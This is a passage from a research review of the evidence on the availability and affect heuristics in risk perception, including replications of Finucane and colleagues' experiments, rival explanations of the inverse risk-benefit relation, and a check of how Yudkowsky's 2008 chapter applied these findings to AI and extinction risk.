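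Most of these experiments were about opinions or personality, and ease might matter more when people judge how often something happens. In the meta-analysis, the effect did not consistently differ between attitudes and other judgments, which included frequency and likelihood. A 1998 study in the collection reported that the number of examples people listed affected how vulnerable they felt to a health risk.

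MacLeod and Campbell timed how long people took to remember a particular kind of event, such as a mutual attraction, and asked how likely it was to happen to them in the next six months. The longer people took, the less likely they thought it was. But someone who has often experienced an attraction will probably remember one quickly and also has good reason to expect another, so people may not have judged from ease of recall.

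Abdulla and Woods (2025) tried to deal with this kind of problem in *I did it before, so I can do it again(?)*. In three experiments, single adults recalled times when they had succeeded or failed in attracting someone, and said how strongly they expected to attract someone in future. Abdulla and Woods took account of age and of how desirable participants thought they were as partners, since either could affect both memory and expectations. They concluded that difficulty in recalling successes lowers expectations. However, two people of the same age who think themselves equally desirable can still have very different romantic histories, so the difficulty may partly reflect real differences in experience.

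None of these experiments asked about causes of death. Fluency predicted judgments poorly in Hertwig and colleagues' study, but newspaper counts don't measure how hard people find it to remember a death, so the study doesn't establish whether ease of recall affects judgments of lethal risks.

Ease of recall could still affect estimates of death tolls more than people's judgments of their own assertiveness. Replication Index suggests that people have settled views of their own personalities, and that ease may have more influence when they know little. In three of the few studies it found credible enough to repeat, people thought a shop was cheaper if they had recalled a few of its low-priced items than if they had recalled many. Most people know little about how many deaths botulism causes, so their estimates might be easier to influence too. But the brands in the 2025 experiments were new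 to everyone, and difficulty still made no detectable difference.

The failed replications don't count against availability by recall, because the researcher in these experiments decides how many examples people produce. A student who lists 12 assertive acts when asked for 12 learns nothing from the number and can sensibly ignore it. The Swiss students reported deaths among people they knew without being given a number to reach, so remembering two deaths from one cause and none from another gave them some evidence about which was more common.

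The 1991 design would also be hard to use with deaths in a social circle, because people know of so few. The Swiss students remembered fewer than two fatal accidents on average, so most couldn't have listed even six. News stories would work better. A researcher could ask some people to list two reports of murders and others to list ten, then ask everyone to estimate how many murders happen in a year. Estimates should be higher after ten reports than after two if people judge by the number they listed, and lower if they judge by how easily the reports came to mind.

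## The experiments on perceived risk and perceived benefit

The evidence for the affect heuristic comes mainly from studies in which people rated the risks and benefits of activities and technologies, such as skiing and pesticides. These ratings have no right answers, so researchers look for an inverse relation, in which perceived risk falls as perceived benefit rises.

### The surveys behind the inverse relation

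Researchers often trace the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit to a 1978 survey by Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two co-authors. It was an early example of psychometric research on risk, in which people rate many hazards on numerical scales and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. Members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands judged thirty activities and technologies. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, a 2005 paper by Slovic, Peters and colleagues, cited the survey as showing that risk and benefit are negatively correlated in people's minds.

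Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, point out that the survey found no significant correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. They repeated the survey online in 2013 with 75 Americans and got the same result. Of these, 42 judged only benefits to society and 33 judged only the risk of dying. The instructions told people judging risks to ignore benefits, and people judging benefits to ignore risks. Each person gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20.

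Vaccinations scored 70 for benefit and 20 for risk, while smoking scored 13 and 56, which fits an inverse relation. But nuclear power (58 and 64), firefighting (59 and 56) and food colouring (17 and 17) did not fit. Across all thirty items the correlation was about .07. With so few items, the 95 percent interval runs from about −.30 to .42, which is consistent with a weak inverse relation but not a strong one.

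Benefits did seem to affect how much risk the 1978 participants would accept. They said how many times safer each activity would have to be, or how many times riskier it could be, and the researchers adjusted its perceived risk by that factor to get an acceptable risk. In 2013, for example, people who judged risks gave motor vehicles a score of 50 and wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable risk was 50 / 7.9, or 6.3. In 1978, acceptable risk rose somewhat with perceived benefit (correlations of .42 and .31 in the two groups), but Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such relation in 2013.

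Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, used two different measures of the relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit and found that it was inverse. They connected it to people's overall evaluation of each activity. Participants also rated activities on scales such as good or bad and nice or awful. The more they liked an activity, the lower they tended to judge its risks and the higher its benefits.

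This connection doesn't establish that liking came first. Someone might work out that pesticides do a lot of harm and little good, and dislike them for that reason. Finucane and colleagues, who included both Alhakami and Slovic, also suggested that people asked about risk might deliberately report the risk that remains after allowing for the benefits. That would produce an inverse relation even if feelings played no part.

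### Why one might expect the opposite

Finucane and colleagues argued that risk and benefit are probably positively correlated in the real world. They reasoned that society tolerates dangerous activities if they are useful, such as surgery, and useless ones if they are harmless, but tends to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless.

Society can create a positive correlation between risk and benefit by getting rid of activities with high risk and low benefit. Suppose every activity has either low or high risk and either low or high benefit, and all four combinations are equally common. The correlation is then zero. If every activity with high risk and low benefit disappears and the other three kinds remain equally common, the correlation becomes +.5.

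Finucane and colleagues hypothesized the positive relation between risk and benefit but did not measure it. Bans also miss many products with high risk and little benefit, such as cigarettes. An inverse relation in people's ratings therefore isn't necessarily a mistake, and a list of mainly cigarettes and vaccines should produce one. It is more surprising when the people who see more benefit in a single technology also see less risk.

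### Judging against the clock

In their first experiment, Finucane and colleagues tested whether the inverse relation gets stronger when people have less time to think. They reasoned that consulting feelings is quick, so people in a hurry should rely on feelings more.

The participants were 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia, with an average age of 19. They rated 23 items, including cars, eating beef and chemical plants, for their risk and benefit to Australian society on 7-point scales. About half of the students rated risks first, and the others rated benefits first. For 28 of the students, a clock on the screen ran down in 5.2 seconds, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

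The researchers computed the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit in several ways. They could average everyone's ratings of each item and see whether the items rated riskier were also rated less beneficial. They could compute a separate correlation across the items for each student. Or they could take one item at a time and see whether the students who thought it riskier also thought it less beneficial.

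| Correlation between risk and benefit | Time limit | No time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Between items, using average ratings | −.80 | −.75 |
| The same, without cigarettes and solar power | −.69 | −.62 |
| Within each student, averaged over students | −.45 | −.33 |
| Within each item, averaged over items | −.37 | −.12 |

The second and third rows exclude cigarettes and solar power because the extreme ratings of these two items strongly influenced the results.

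All four correlations were more negative under time pressure, but the size of the change depends on the method. It was small for the item averages. For the correlations within students, the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance even in a one-tailed test (p = .05), which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .11.

The change was clearest within items. The correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items, and the difference was statistically significant for five. For alcoholic drinks, it fell from .07 without a time limit to −.71 with one. But the same students rated every item, so the 23 comparisons are not independent tests. Slovic and colleagues later wrote that the inverse relation "increased greatly" under time pressure, which fits the results within items much better than the other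 results.

The time limit also made only a small difference to how long students spent. Those under pressure took about 101 seconds over their risk ratings, compared with 127 for the others. If those totals cover the 23 items, the averages were 4.4 and 5.5 seconds per item. Even the students without a limit judged quickly, so the experiment tested only a slight difference in speed.

There appears to be no direct replication of this experiment. More recent surveys test only whether perceived risk and perceived benefit are inversely related, and their results seem to depend on how researchers ask the questions. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokolowska and Rey (2025) had 382 people each rate both the risks and the benefits of 24 activities and technologies, and found a very strong inverse relation in the individual answers. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no inverse relation,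 but they had some people judge the risks and others judge the benefits.

The choice of items may contribute to this difference. Sokolowska and Rey added nine items related to current concerns, such as global warming and fake news, in which few people would see much benefit. But item choice doesn't easily explain why the Australian students' average ratings correlated at −.75 without a time limit. Eleven of Fox-Glassman and Weber's items closely match items on the Australian list, and across these eleven the Americans' ratings still correlated at only about .11. Having the same person rate both risk and benefit may matter more, though the Americans also had firmer instructions to keep the two apart.

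Chambers oversaw the review of a plan to repeat the 1978 survey (*Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*, 2022). One reviewer, Toby Wise, calculated that comparing average ratings for 14 items could reliably detect only a correlation of about .68 or stronger, however many people took part. No results from the project appear to have been published.

### Four messages about three technologies

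Finucane and colleagues' second experiment tested whether changing people's view of a technology's risks would also change their view of its benefits, and vice versa. University of Oregon undergraduates rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated all three again. The article reports 213 students in one place, but its four groups add up to 219, the number used in the analysis.

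Each group read only one kind of message. For nuclear power, the high-risk message described radioactive waste and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, while the low-risk message described a good safety record and close federal supervision. The high-benefit message described an almost unlimited supply of electricity that didn't depend on imported oil. The low-benefit message described nuclear power as a small share of the country's electricity that solar power, wind and energy conservation could replace.

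If people use the affect heuristic, a message that is only about risk and makes nuclear power seem safer should make them like it more, and so judge it more beneficial. People who reason separately about risk and benefit should not change their benefit rating after reading the same message.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with the original messages. Two teams preregistered and ran separate studies, one with Americans and one with Britons. After exclusions, each study had 776 participants. The table shows what happened to the rating that the message didn't mention.

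| Message | Prediction | Original experiment | Average change in the replication, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit is high | Perceived risk falls | Fell for all three technologies | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Perceived risk rises | Rose only for natural gas | −0.14 |
| Risk is high | Perceived benefit falls | Fell for all three technologies | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Perceived benefit rises | Rose for all three technologies | +0.74 |

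Three of the four predictions held in both experiments. In the original experiment, for example, the low-risk message about nuclear power lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised its benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02.

The prediction for low benefit failed in the replication. People who read that a technology had few benefits lowered their benefit ratings, as intended, but didn't raise their risk ratings. Efendic and colleagues suggested that news of low benefits may not stir much feeling. The nuclear message fits this idea, since a list of alternative energy sources isn't very alarming. They also suggested that people may know that useless things are rarely very dangerous, which is the pattern Finucane and colleagues expected in the real world.

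Individual answers in the original experiment were much less consistent than the averages. Each of the 219 students read a message about each of three technologies, which gave 657 cases. The message moved the rating it addressed in the intended direction in 50 percent of cases, had no effect in 33 percent and moved it in the opposite direction in 16 percent.

| Cases counted | Unmentioned rating moved as predicted | Moved the opposite way | Didn't change |
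|---|---|---|---|
| All 657 | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| The 331 in which the message worked | 45% | 23% | 31% |

The first row is the safer test because it includes everyone. The second row leaves out people according to how they responded to the message, and those who remain may be more willing to change their ratings. In both rows, the unmentioned rating moved as predicted in less than half of the cases, but more often than it moved the opposite way. The experiment therefore shows a tendency in the group, but it can't show that most people judge risk and benefit from one impression.

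Finucane and colleagues also reported a correlation of −.75 between changes in the mentioned and unmentioned ratings. Efendic and colleagues obtained −.87 in the American sample and −.84 in the British one. Each correlation comes from only twelve points, one for each combination of message and technology. The points are t-values, which divide an average change by its standard error. Six of the messages were meant to push a rating up and six to push one down, so even a small effect on the other rating can produce a strong correlation if it is consistent. The average changes, of up to about one point on a 10-point scale, better show how much the messages mattered.

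Efendic and colleagues confirmed the overall pattern with a model that accounted for each person having rated three technologies. They knew of no other direct replication of the experiment when they wrote their article.

### Whether the common cause is a feeling

In 2000, Finucane and colleagues concluded that their experiments "strongly suggest" an important role for affect, and that affect could explain at least part of the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. They acknowledged that neither experiment ruled out other ways of thinking. In 2005, Slovic and colleagues made a stronger claim, that the two experiments demonstrate that affect influences judgment directly and isn't just a response to an earlier analysis.

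But neither experiment measured what participants felt. The researchers changed the time available or the information people read, and inferred the feeling from the ratings. The same results could come from anything that raises one rating and lowers the other. Call this common cause X, and suppose that

risk rating = a − b × X + separate thoughts about risk

benefit rating = c + d × X + separate thoughts about benefit

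where b and d are positive. If the separate thoughts are unrelated to X and to each other, the covariance between the two ratings is −b × d × var(X), so the relation is inverse whatever X stands for. It could be a feeling about nuclear power, or a belief that the people who run the industry are competent. A good safety record would strengthen that belief, and a reader who now thought the industry well run might also expect it to supply electricity more reliably. All four predictions in the table would be the same.

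Time pressure doesn't identify X either. Suppose b, d and the variance of X are all 1, and separate thoughts add a variance of 2 to each rating. The correlation is then −1/3, or −.33. If hurried people have fewer separate thoughts, and these add a variance of only 1.2, the correlation becomes −1/2.2, or −.45. These two values match the average correlations within students in the first experiment, even though X and the way people use it stay the same throughout the calculation.

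If a belief rather than a feeling explained the results, telling people about a technology's benefits would still tend to lower their estimates of its risks. But we could no longer conclude that changing how people feel, without telling them anything, would change their judgments. The inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit would also be harder to call a bias, because people who think a technology is competently run can sensibly expect both fewer accidents and more benefits.

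Efendic and colleagues also described their results as consistent with the affect heuristic but not as evidence that affect was the cause. They asked the American participants about their current mood and found the inverse relation somewhat stronger among those who felt more pleasant. In an earlier experiment, Västfjäll and colleagues had found it stronger after putting people in a bad mood. The two results don't directly conflict, since few of the Americans felt bad, but together they don't show that one kind of mood makes people rely on affect.

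A better test would change people's feelings about a hazard without giving them new information, which is hard to do. Efendic and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Keller and others in which photographs of houses in flooded regions raised perceived risk. The photographs may have frightened people, but they also gave them examples of floods to remember.

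## Other explanations of the inverse relation between risk and benefit

The common cause of people's judgments of risk and benefit could be a feeling, but it could also be a general attitude, trust in the people who run a technology, or accurate knowledge.

Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, tested whether the relation depends on the same person giving both ratings. They analysed ratings of 64 activities, on 7-point scales, from 575 Swedes aged 19 to 35. Of these, 187 rated both risks and benefits, 195 rated only risks, and 193 rated only benefits. The average risk and benefit ratings correlated at −.85 in the group that rated both, and at −.86 when the risk ratings came from one group and the benefit ratings from another.

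Having separate groups therefore can't by itself explain why Fox-Glassman and Weber found no inverse relation. Skagerlund and colleagues, who included Slovic, concluded that the affect heuristic is robust. But several other explanations also predict a correlation like −.86.

### Answers about net value

Someone asked how beneficial motorcycles are might think of cheap transport, deduct something for the crashes, and report what is left. Asked about the risks, the same person might deduct something for the benefits. Suppose R and B are the person's separate impressions of risk and benefit, and k is the share of one that they deduct from the other:

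risk rating = R − k × B

benefit rating = B − k × R

Suppose people rating an item's risk deduct a fraction k of its benefit (B) from its risk (R), and people rating its benefit deduct the same fraction of R from B. If R and B are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the two ratings correlate at −2k / (1 + k²). Deducting 30 percent is enough to produce a correlation of −.55.

If people are deducting risks from benefits, the inverse relation should disappear when they understand that they must not. Fox-Glassman and Weber told people to judge "the gross benefits, not the net benefits", in wording copied closely from the 1978 survey, and neither survey found an inverse relation. The Swedish questionnaire asked only how risky or beneficial each activity was, and the inverse relation was strong.

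That fits the net-value explanation, but the surveys differed in other ways. The American instructions defined risk as the risk of dying, and benefit as the total value to society in a year. They also pointed out that an activity affecting few people has less total benefit. Thinking in totals could raise the correlation, because a widely used product like the car does a lot of good and also kills a lot of people. To isolate the effect of deducting, researchers would have to give both kinds of instruction to people rating the same list.

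Finucane and colleagues argued that deducting risk from benefit takes deliberate thought, so hurrying people should weaken the inverse relation, but they reported that it became stronger. This is a reasonable answer, though some of their analyses gave only weak evidence of a stronger relation.

The replication by Efendic and colleagues provides better evidence against the net-value explanation. Under that explanation, people who learned that a technology had few benefits should have deducted less from its risks and rated it riskier, but they didn't. Efendic and colleagues also suggest, more simply, that people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Rating risk and rating benefit would then be nearly the same task with the scale reversed.

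### Attitudes and trust

A person might oppose nuclear power because of its connection with weapons, and then assume it is both unsafe and unnecessary. In this explanation, a general attitude comes first and any bad feeling follows from it. Finucane and colleagues compared their results to the halo effect, in which people with a good overall impression of something also credit it with particular good qualities.

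People might also adjust their second rating to appear consistent with their first. This is unlikely to be the main cause of the inverse relation, because people in the Swedish study who rated only benefits had no risk ratings to match. They could still have wanted their beliefs about risk and benefit to fit together.

The attitude explanation is hard to test against the affect heuristic because Finucane and colleagues use "affect" both for a state that people feel, such as happiness, and for the goodness or badness that people associate with a thing. In the second sense, affect is almost the same as a general attitude, so the two explanations hardly differ. They do differ in the first sense, because someone can disapprove of pesticides without feeling much.

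A survey of about 800 Germans who take dietary supplements, *Exploring motivations, information behavior, perceptions, and intentions among dietary supplement users*, measured general attitude as well as perceived risk and benefit. Risk and benefit correlated at −.31. Attitude correlated at .41 with benefit and −.18 with risk. If attitude were the only thing connecting risk and benefit, they would correlate at about

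.41 × (−.18) = −.07

Attitude as measured in this survey therefore accounts for only a small part of the inverse relation. A more accurate measure might account for more.

Trust could affect both ratings in a similar way. Siegrist and Cvetkovich found in 2000 that people's trust in the competence of authorities was correlated with the risks and benefits they perceived (cited in Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024, *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*). Most people can't inspect a reactor or a vaccine factory, so it makes sense for them to rely on what they think of the people in charge.

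But trust can't explain the inverse relation in general. It should matter little for activities that no company or authority runs, yet Skagerlund and colleagues found a correlation of −.76 among sensation-seeking activities such as skydiving. Trust also doesn't easily explain why the high-benefit message about nuclear power lowered perceived risk, since the message contained nothing about how well anyone runs the plants.

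### Accurate beliefs and expert knowledge

Some activities really are dangerous and of little use, and others are safe and useful, so people can rate risk and benefit inversely without relying on the affect heuristic. In a second study, Skagerlund and colleagues gave their list to 41 university students, who on average rated taking cocaine 6.22 for risk and 1.59 for benefit, and drinking water 1.67 for risk and 6.04 for benefit.

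The Swedish list also included ecstasy and shoplifting, which society has banned. The more banned items a list contains, the more negative the correlation should be, even among people who judge every item correctly.

Differences in quality can also create a real inverse relation between risk and benefit among things of the same kind, since a manufacturer that builds good brakes probably builds good engines too. Experts should show the inverse relation at least as strongly as the public if it comes from knowledge of real patterns like this one, but less strongly if it comes from relying on feelings in place of knowledge.

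The evidence on experts doesn't settle this. Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, review some studies in which experts and the public differed about the risks of things like nuclear power, surgery and X-rays, and others in which they didn't. But even if experts think X-rays are safer than other people do, their ratings of risk and benefit could be just as strongly related. Sokolowska and Sleboda (2015), in *The Inverse Relation Between Risks and Benefits*, said that earlier research had not clearly established how the inverse relation is influenced by expertise or by how general the question is.

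A Polish article on both subjects, *Zależność odwrotna* ("The inverse relation"), reports three studies with a total of 467 people. In one, members of the public judged five ways of producing energy. Affect influenced their judgments of overall risk and benefit but not of specific consequences. Vague questions may therefore let people rely more on an overall impression. This could be another reason why the Swedish questionnaire produced different results from the American one, which specified what to count.

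### How the correlation depends on the calculation

The same ratings can show a positive or an inverse relation, depending on how researchers calculate the correlation. Suppose three people rate the risk and benefit of three things on a 7-point scale. Each cell lists risk first, then benefit.

| | Bicycles | Cars | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 5 | 4, 4 | 7, 3 |
| Ben | 5, 1 | 2, 6 | 5, 5 |
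| Carla | 3, 3 | 6, 2 | 3, 7 |
| Average | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |

The correlation between risk and benefit is +1 across the three averages, but it is negative within each person's ratings (−1 for Anna and −.65 for both Ben and Carla). It is also −1 across the three people for any one item, such as bicycles.

Average ratings can show a pattern that no individual's ratings show, because people like different things. For example, suppose Anna likes bicycles, Ben likes cars and Carla likes surgery, and each rates their favourite as safer and more beneficial than the others do. These preferences cancel out in the averages, which can show surgery as both riskier and more beneficial than cycling even though none of the three rated it that way.

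Every participant could therefore have used the affect heuristic even though Fox-Glassman and Weber's averages show no correlation between risk and benefit. Each participant judged only risks or only benefits, so nobody could calculate a correlation for an individual.

Averages can also make an inverse relation look stronger than it is for individuals. In the Swedish group that rated both risk and benefit, the average ratings correlated at −.85, but the correlations for individuals averaged −.50. Averaging removes much of the random variation in people's answers, along with any preferences they don't share.

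Correlations across people for a single item tend to be weaker still. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, a survey on unlawful file sharing, found correlations of −.15 for music and −.20 for e-books. It called this a fairly strong effect because Finucane and colleagues had found an average of −.12 without time pressure. Yet a correlation of −.20 accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in perceived risk. The correlation could also reflect experience, because someone who has downloaded hundreds of books without getting caught has reason to think the benefit is large and the risk is small.

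The choice of items also affects the correlation. Skagerlund and colleagues found correlations of −.92 for health, −.82 for social and economic activities, and −.35 for recreation. They thought the correlation for recreation was weaker because pastimes such as chess and watching television involve so little obvious risk or benefit. If the items hardly differ, there is little variation to correlate.

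People's ratings of an activity can also depend on what else is on the list. In a review for Peer Community in Registered Reports, which assesses study plans before researchers collect their data, one reviewer noted that people judge risks by comparing them with other risks they have in mind. Skiing, for example, may seem more dangerous on a list of board games than on a list that includes skydiving.

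### Random errors and response habits

People in a hurry make more mistakes, but random mistakes can't explain why an inverse relation would get stronger under time pressure. If the errors in the two ratings are unrelated to each other and to people's real views, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of risk ratings × reliability of benefit ratings)

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that isn't random error. If the true correlation between risk and benefit ratings is −.60 and both ratings have a reliability of .5, the observed correlation is only −.30. Random errors under time pressure should therefore have moved Finucane and colleagues' correlations towards zero.

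Some people give high numbers to almost everything, an error that affects both ratings in the same way and makes the correlation across people more positive. If time pressure reduced this habit, the inverse relation would look stronger. A reviewer of the original article similarly suggested that hurried students might have moved the mouse less far from where it started. Finucane and colleagues replied that the trials had no fixed starting point and that they saw no obvious way for the physical task to make the correlations more negative.

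Response habits may also explain a surprising result from Sleboda and Lagerkvist, who asked 3,228 Swedes about the harms and benefits of five technologies, including pesticides, vaccines and gene technology for plants. The participants also completed a questionnaire on need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking. If the inverse relation comes from quick feelings, people who enjoy thinking should show it less.

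Among the 635 people with the highest scores, harm and benefit to humans were inversely related for every technology, with correlations from −.39 to −.60. Among the 500 with the lowest scores, the correlations were positive, from .34 to .44.

The positive correlations may come from people who agreed with whatever was in front of them. The questionnaire had 30 statements, each with a 5-point scale, and agreement counted towards a high score on 12 statements and towards a low score on 18. Someone who answered 4, mild agreement, to every statement would score

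12 × 4 + 18 × 2 = 84

This person would be in the low group, which consisted of people who scored below about 87.5. Someone who answers like this may also rate both harm and benefit fairly high. The low group's average harm and benefit ratings for all five technologies were nearly identical, between 6.7 and 7.4 on an 11-point scale.

The inverse relation in the high group is harder to dismiss, and it counts against the idea that careful thought removes the relation. People who enjoy thinking may work harder to make their beliefs consistent. Sleboda and Lagerkvist cite research by Kahan in which people who were better with numbers were more polarised about climate change and nuclear power.

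They also report that harm and benefit were far apart in the high group even among people with a neutral attitude, which would be odd if good or bad feelings produced the difference. But they defined "neutral" as the middle of the attitudes people actually had. For vaccines, the average attitude was 76 out of 100 in the high group and 59 in the low group, so the middle attitude was probably favourable.

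### Careful thinkers and hurried choosers

The second study by Skagerlund and colleagues suggests the opposite. In it, 41 students took tests of intelligence, memory, attention and arithmetic. They also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

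Students who solved more puzzles had a weaker inverse relation between risk and benefit (a correlation of .44), as did more intelligent students (.47). When the researchers controlled for intelligence, the correlation with the puzzles fell to .32 and was barely significant (p = .043), and the correlations with arithmetic and numeracy disappeared. With 41 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the .32 runs from about .01 to .57. The study was exploratory and tested eight measures, and the researchers advised caution.

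These students and the people in the much larger survey differed in age and education, and solving puzzles isn't the same as enjoying thinking. Still, the two studies don't consistently support the idea that people who think more carefully show a weaker inverse relation.

Newer research also raises doubts about whether time pressure makes people rely on feelings. In *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, Philips, Pachur and colleagues had 153 Belgian students choose between medicines with different possible side effects, and between lotteries with matching losses of money. They used "affect heuristic" for a rule for making choices, picking the option whose worst outcome would be less upsetting, however likely that outcome is.

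Suppose one medicine has a 10 percent chance of causing insomnia and another has a 60 percent chance of causing itching. A student would pay €40 to avoid insomnia and €15 to avoid itching. The expected losses are €4 and €9, so the first medicine is better on average. But if the student ignores the probabilities and considers only which side effect is more upsetting, they will choose the second.

About 61 percent of the students mainly followed this rule when choosing medicines, whether or not the researchers had told them to hurry. When the choices involved money, over 80 percent followed expected value in both conditions. The instruction to hurry cut the typical decision from 4.8 seconds to 3.0, a larger reduction than in Finucane and colleagues' experiment, but it didn't make students more likely to use the affect heuristic.

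A strict deadline might have had more effect, but Philips and colleagues avoided one because it might only have caused more mistakes. Choosing a medicine also differs from rating risks and benefits. Still, the result shows that one can't assume people rely on their feelings whenever they have less time.

### Testing whether feelings cause the relation

Slovic and his co-authors have answered some of the objections to the affect heuristic. The inverse relation appeared even when separate groups rated risk and benefit, so it doesn't depend on the same people giving both ratings. The experiment with messages showed that the relation isn't only a result of which items are on the list. Neither study tested whether feelings were responsible.

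In their replication, Efendic and colleagues found that when a message addressed either risk or benefit, changes in that rating statistically accounted for changes in the other, as one would expect if people infer one from the other. But a feeling that affected both ratings would also make them change together, so this analysis can't distinguish between the two explanations.

A convincing test would change people's feelings without giving them information about risks or benefits, check that the feelings had changed, and see whether their ratings of both risk and benefit changed too. Only measuring feelings is not enough. Alempaki and co-authors ran experiments on willingness to take risks with over 1,900 participants, and prompted some of them to think of a positive or a negative experience. People who felt better took more risks, but the prompts had no systematic effect on risk-taking. The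 correlation alone could have suggested that improving people's mood makes them take more risks.

Efendić and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Efendić that compared affect with availability by recall and found that manipulating availability influenced judgments of risk more than manipulating affect did.

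## How AI risk writers of the 2000s used the findings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, discussed both heuristics in his chapter on cognitive biases for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. He circulated a draft in 2006 and, in the email *Two draft papers*, asked readers to point out any "gross mistakes" while he could still correct them. He had also written a chapter on AI, and advised anyone planning to read both to start with the one on biases.

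The chapter covers about ten biases. Availability and affect get roughly a page each.

### From letters and floods to human extinction

Yudkowsky builds his case on availability from five pieces of evidence:

1. Most people think that R is more often the first letter of an English word than the third, because words beginning with R are easier to recall.
2. People misjudge how many deaths different causes bring about, and for example put homicide above diabetes and stomach cancer.
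3. These errors correlate strongly with newspaper coverage.
4. People refuse to buy flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices, and those who live on flood plains treat recent floods as the worst they need to worry about.
5. Dams and levees make floods rarer, which apparently leads people to take fewer precautions, so that average yearly damage rises.

He presents all five as findings and cites a source for each except the refusal of subsidised insurance. From these he generalises that most people do not seem to extrapolate from small hazards to large ones, and instead treat the small hazards they have experienced as an upper limit. The book's "most people" is slightly more cautious than the "people" in the August draft, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006). He then writes, without qualification, that a society well protected against minor hazards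 "will take no action against major risks". His only example is building on flood plains.

Yudkowsky takes one sentence to extend the findings to risks that nobody has experienced. He writes that people "may tend" to underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never been through one. He hedges the claim with both "may" and "tend" and cites no study for it. In a footnote, he credits Ćirković with a possible exception, the eruption of the Toba volcano around 73,000 BCE, which may have left only a few thousand people alive. But the eruption long predates writing, so nobody remembers it.

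Of the five pieces of evidence, only the two about floods resemble this conclusion. The people who judged letters and causes of death had read, seen or heard about them many times. They misjudged how common these things are and overestimated many of the rare ones.

The page on availability doesn't mention AI either. Yudkowsky connects the two later, when he discusses films, and there the problem is an example that does come to mind. He complains that journalists writing about AI bring up the *Terminator* films as if they were "an illustrative historical case". He calls this generalising from fictional evidence, a mixture of availability and anchoring. Elsewhere in the chapter he warns that vivid, specific scenarios can raise people's probability estimates. On his account, then, availability could make an AI catastrophe seem more likely to some people and less likely to others.

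Near the end he asks why more people aren't doing something about risks of extinction. He lists ten possible reasons, each hedged with "may". One is that people don't remember any past extinctions, and another is that they take good news about a technology's benefits as good news about its risks. He then adds an eleventh, that people see nobody else reacting and conclude there is no emergency. Availability is a small part of this explanation, which might surprise a reader who knew only the later retellings.

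### Affect and future technologies

The page on affect starts with an experiment in which people rated their support for buying new airport safety equipment from 0 to 20. Average support was 10.4 when the equipment would save 150 lives, but 13.6 when it would save 98 percent of 150 lives. Even saving 85 percent of 150 lives got more support than saving all 150. The usual explanation is that people find it hard to judge how good saving 150 lives is, but easily see that 98 percent is close to the maximum.

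Yudkowsky then summarises the two experiments by Finucane and colleagues and adds Yoav Ganzach's 2001 study of financial analysts. When analysts judged unfamiliar stocks, they expected the riskier ones to have lower returns, as if they were rating each stock good or bad overall. They expected higher returns from riskier stocks when the stocks were familiar, as economic theory predicts, since investors want to be paid for taking risks.

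Ganzach's study matters most to the argument about AI because it suggests when people will rely on affect. Yudkowsky reasons that people usually know little about future technologies, much as the analysts knew little about unfamiliar stocks. He therefore finds it "not surprising" that their attitudes divide into overall liking and disliking. This extrapolation from stocks is reasonable but untested, and he cites no survey in which people's views of future technologies followed this pattern.

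The evidence he offers is his own history. When he first thought about these subjects, he expected the largest benefits from AI and felt no anxiety about it. He expected smaller benefits from biotechnology than from nanotechnology, but worried more about an engineered virus than about misuse of nanotechnology. After working through the problems in detail, he ranked the benefits much as before, but his worries had reversed, and the most powerful technologies now seemed to carry the most difficult risks.

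That is a good illustration of how the affect heuristic would work, but weak evidence that it was the cause, since he might simply have known nothing about the dangers of AI at first. The argument also works only for people who like AI, because disliking it would make its risks seem larger.

Yudkowsky also discusses affect in connection with scope neglect, the tendency to value a problem without much regard to its size. In one study, people would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In another, a 600-fold increase in the risk from chlorinated drinking water raised what people would pay only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. He reports that the most widely accepted explanation is that people respond to the image of a single exhausted bird and hardly at all to the number of birds. He also mentions two rival explanations,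 that people pay just enough to feel good about themselves and that they have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment".

This gives him a second way for affect to make people neglect a risk, even if they don't like the technology. If 100 million deaths feel hardly worse than 10 million, people won't try much harder to prevent them. But this effect concerns how much people care about a catastrophe, and they could care too little even if they judged its probability correctly.

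### Checking the citations

Most of the chapter's statements about the two heuristics match their sources, but several are simpler or stronger than the results.

| Statement in the chapter | What the research found |
|---|---|
| Most people think R is more often the first letter than the third | Correct for 1973, but in the 2016 replication only about half chose first place |
| People overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones | Correct for the causes on the 1978 list |
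| People judged accidents to cause as many deaths as disease | Correct for the direct estimates, but not for all the comparisons |
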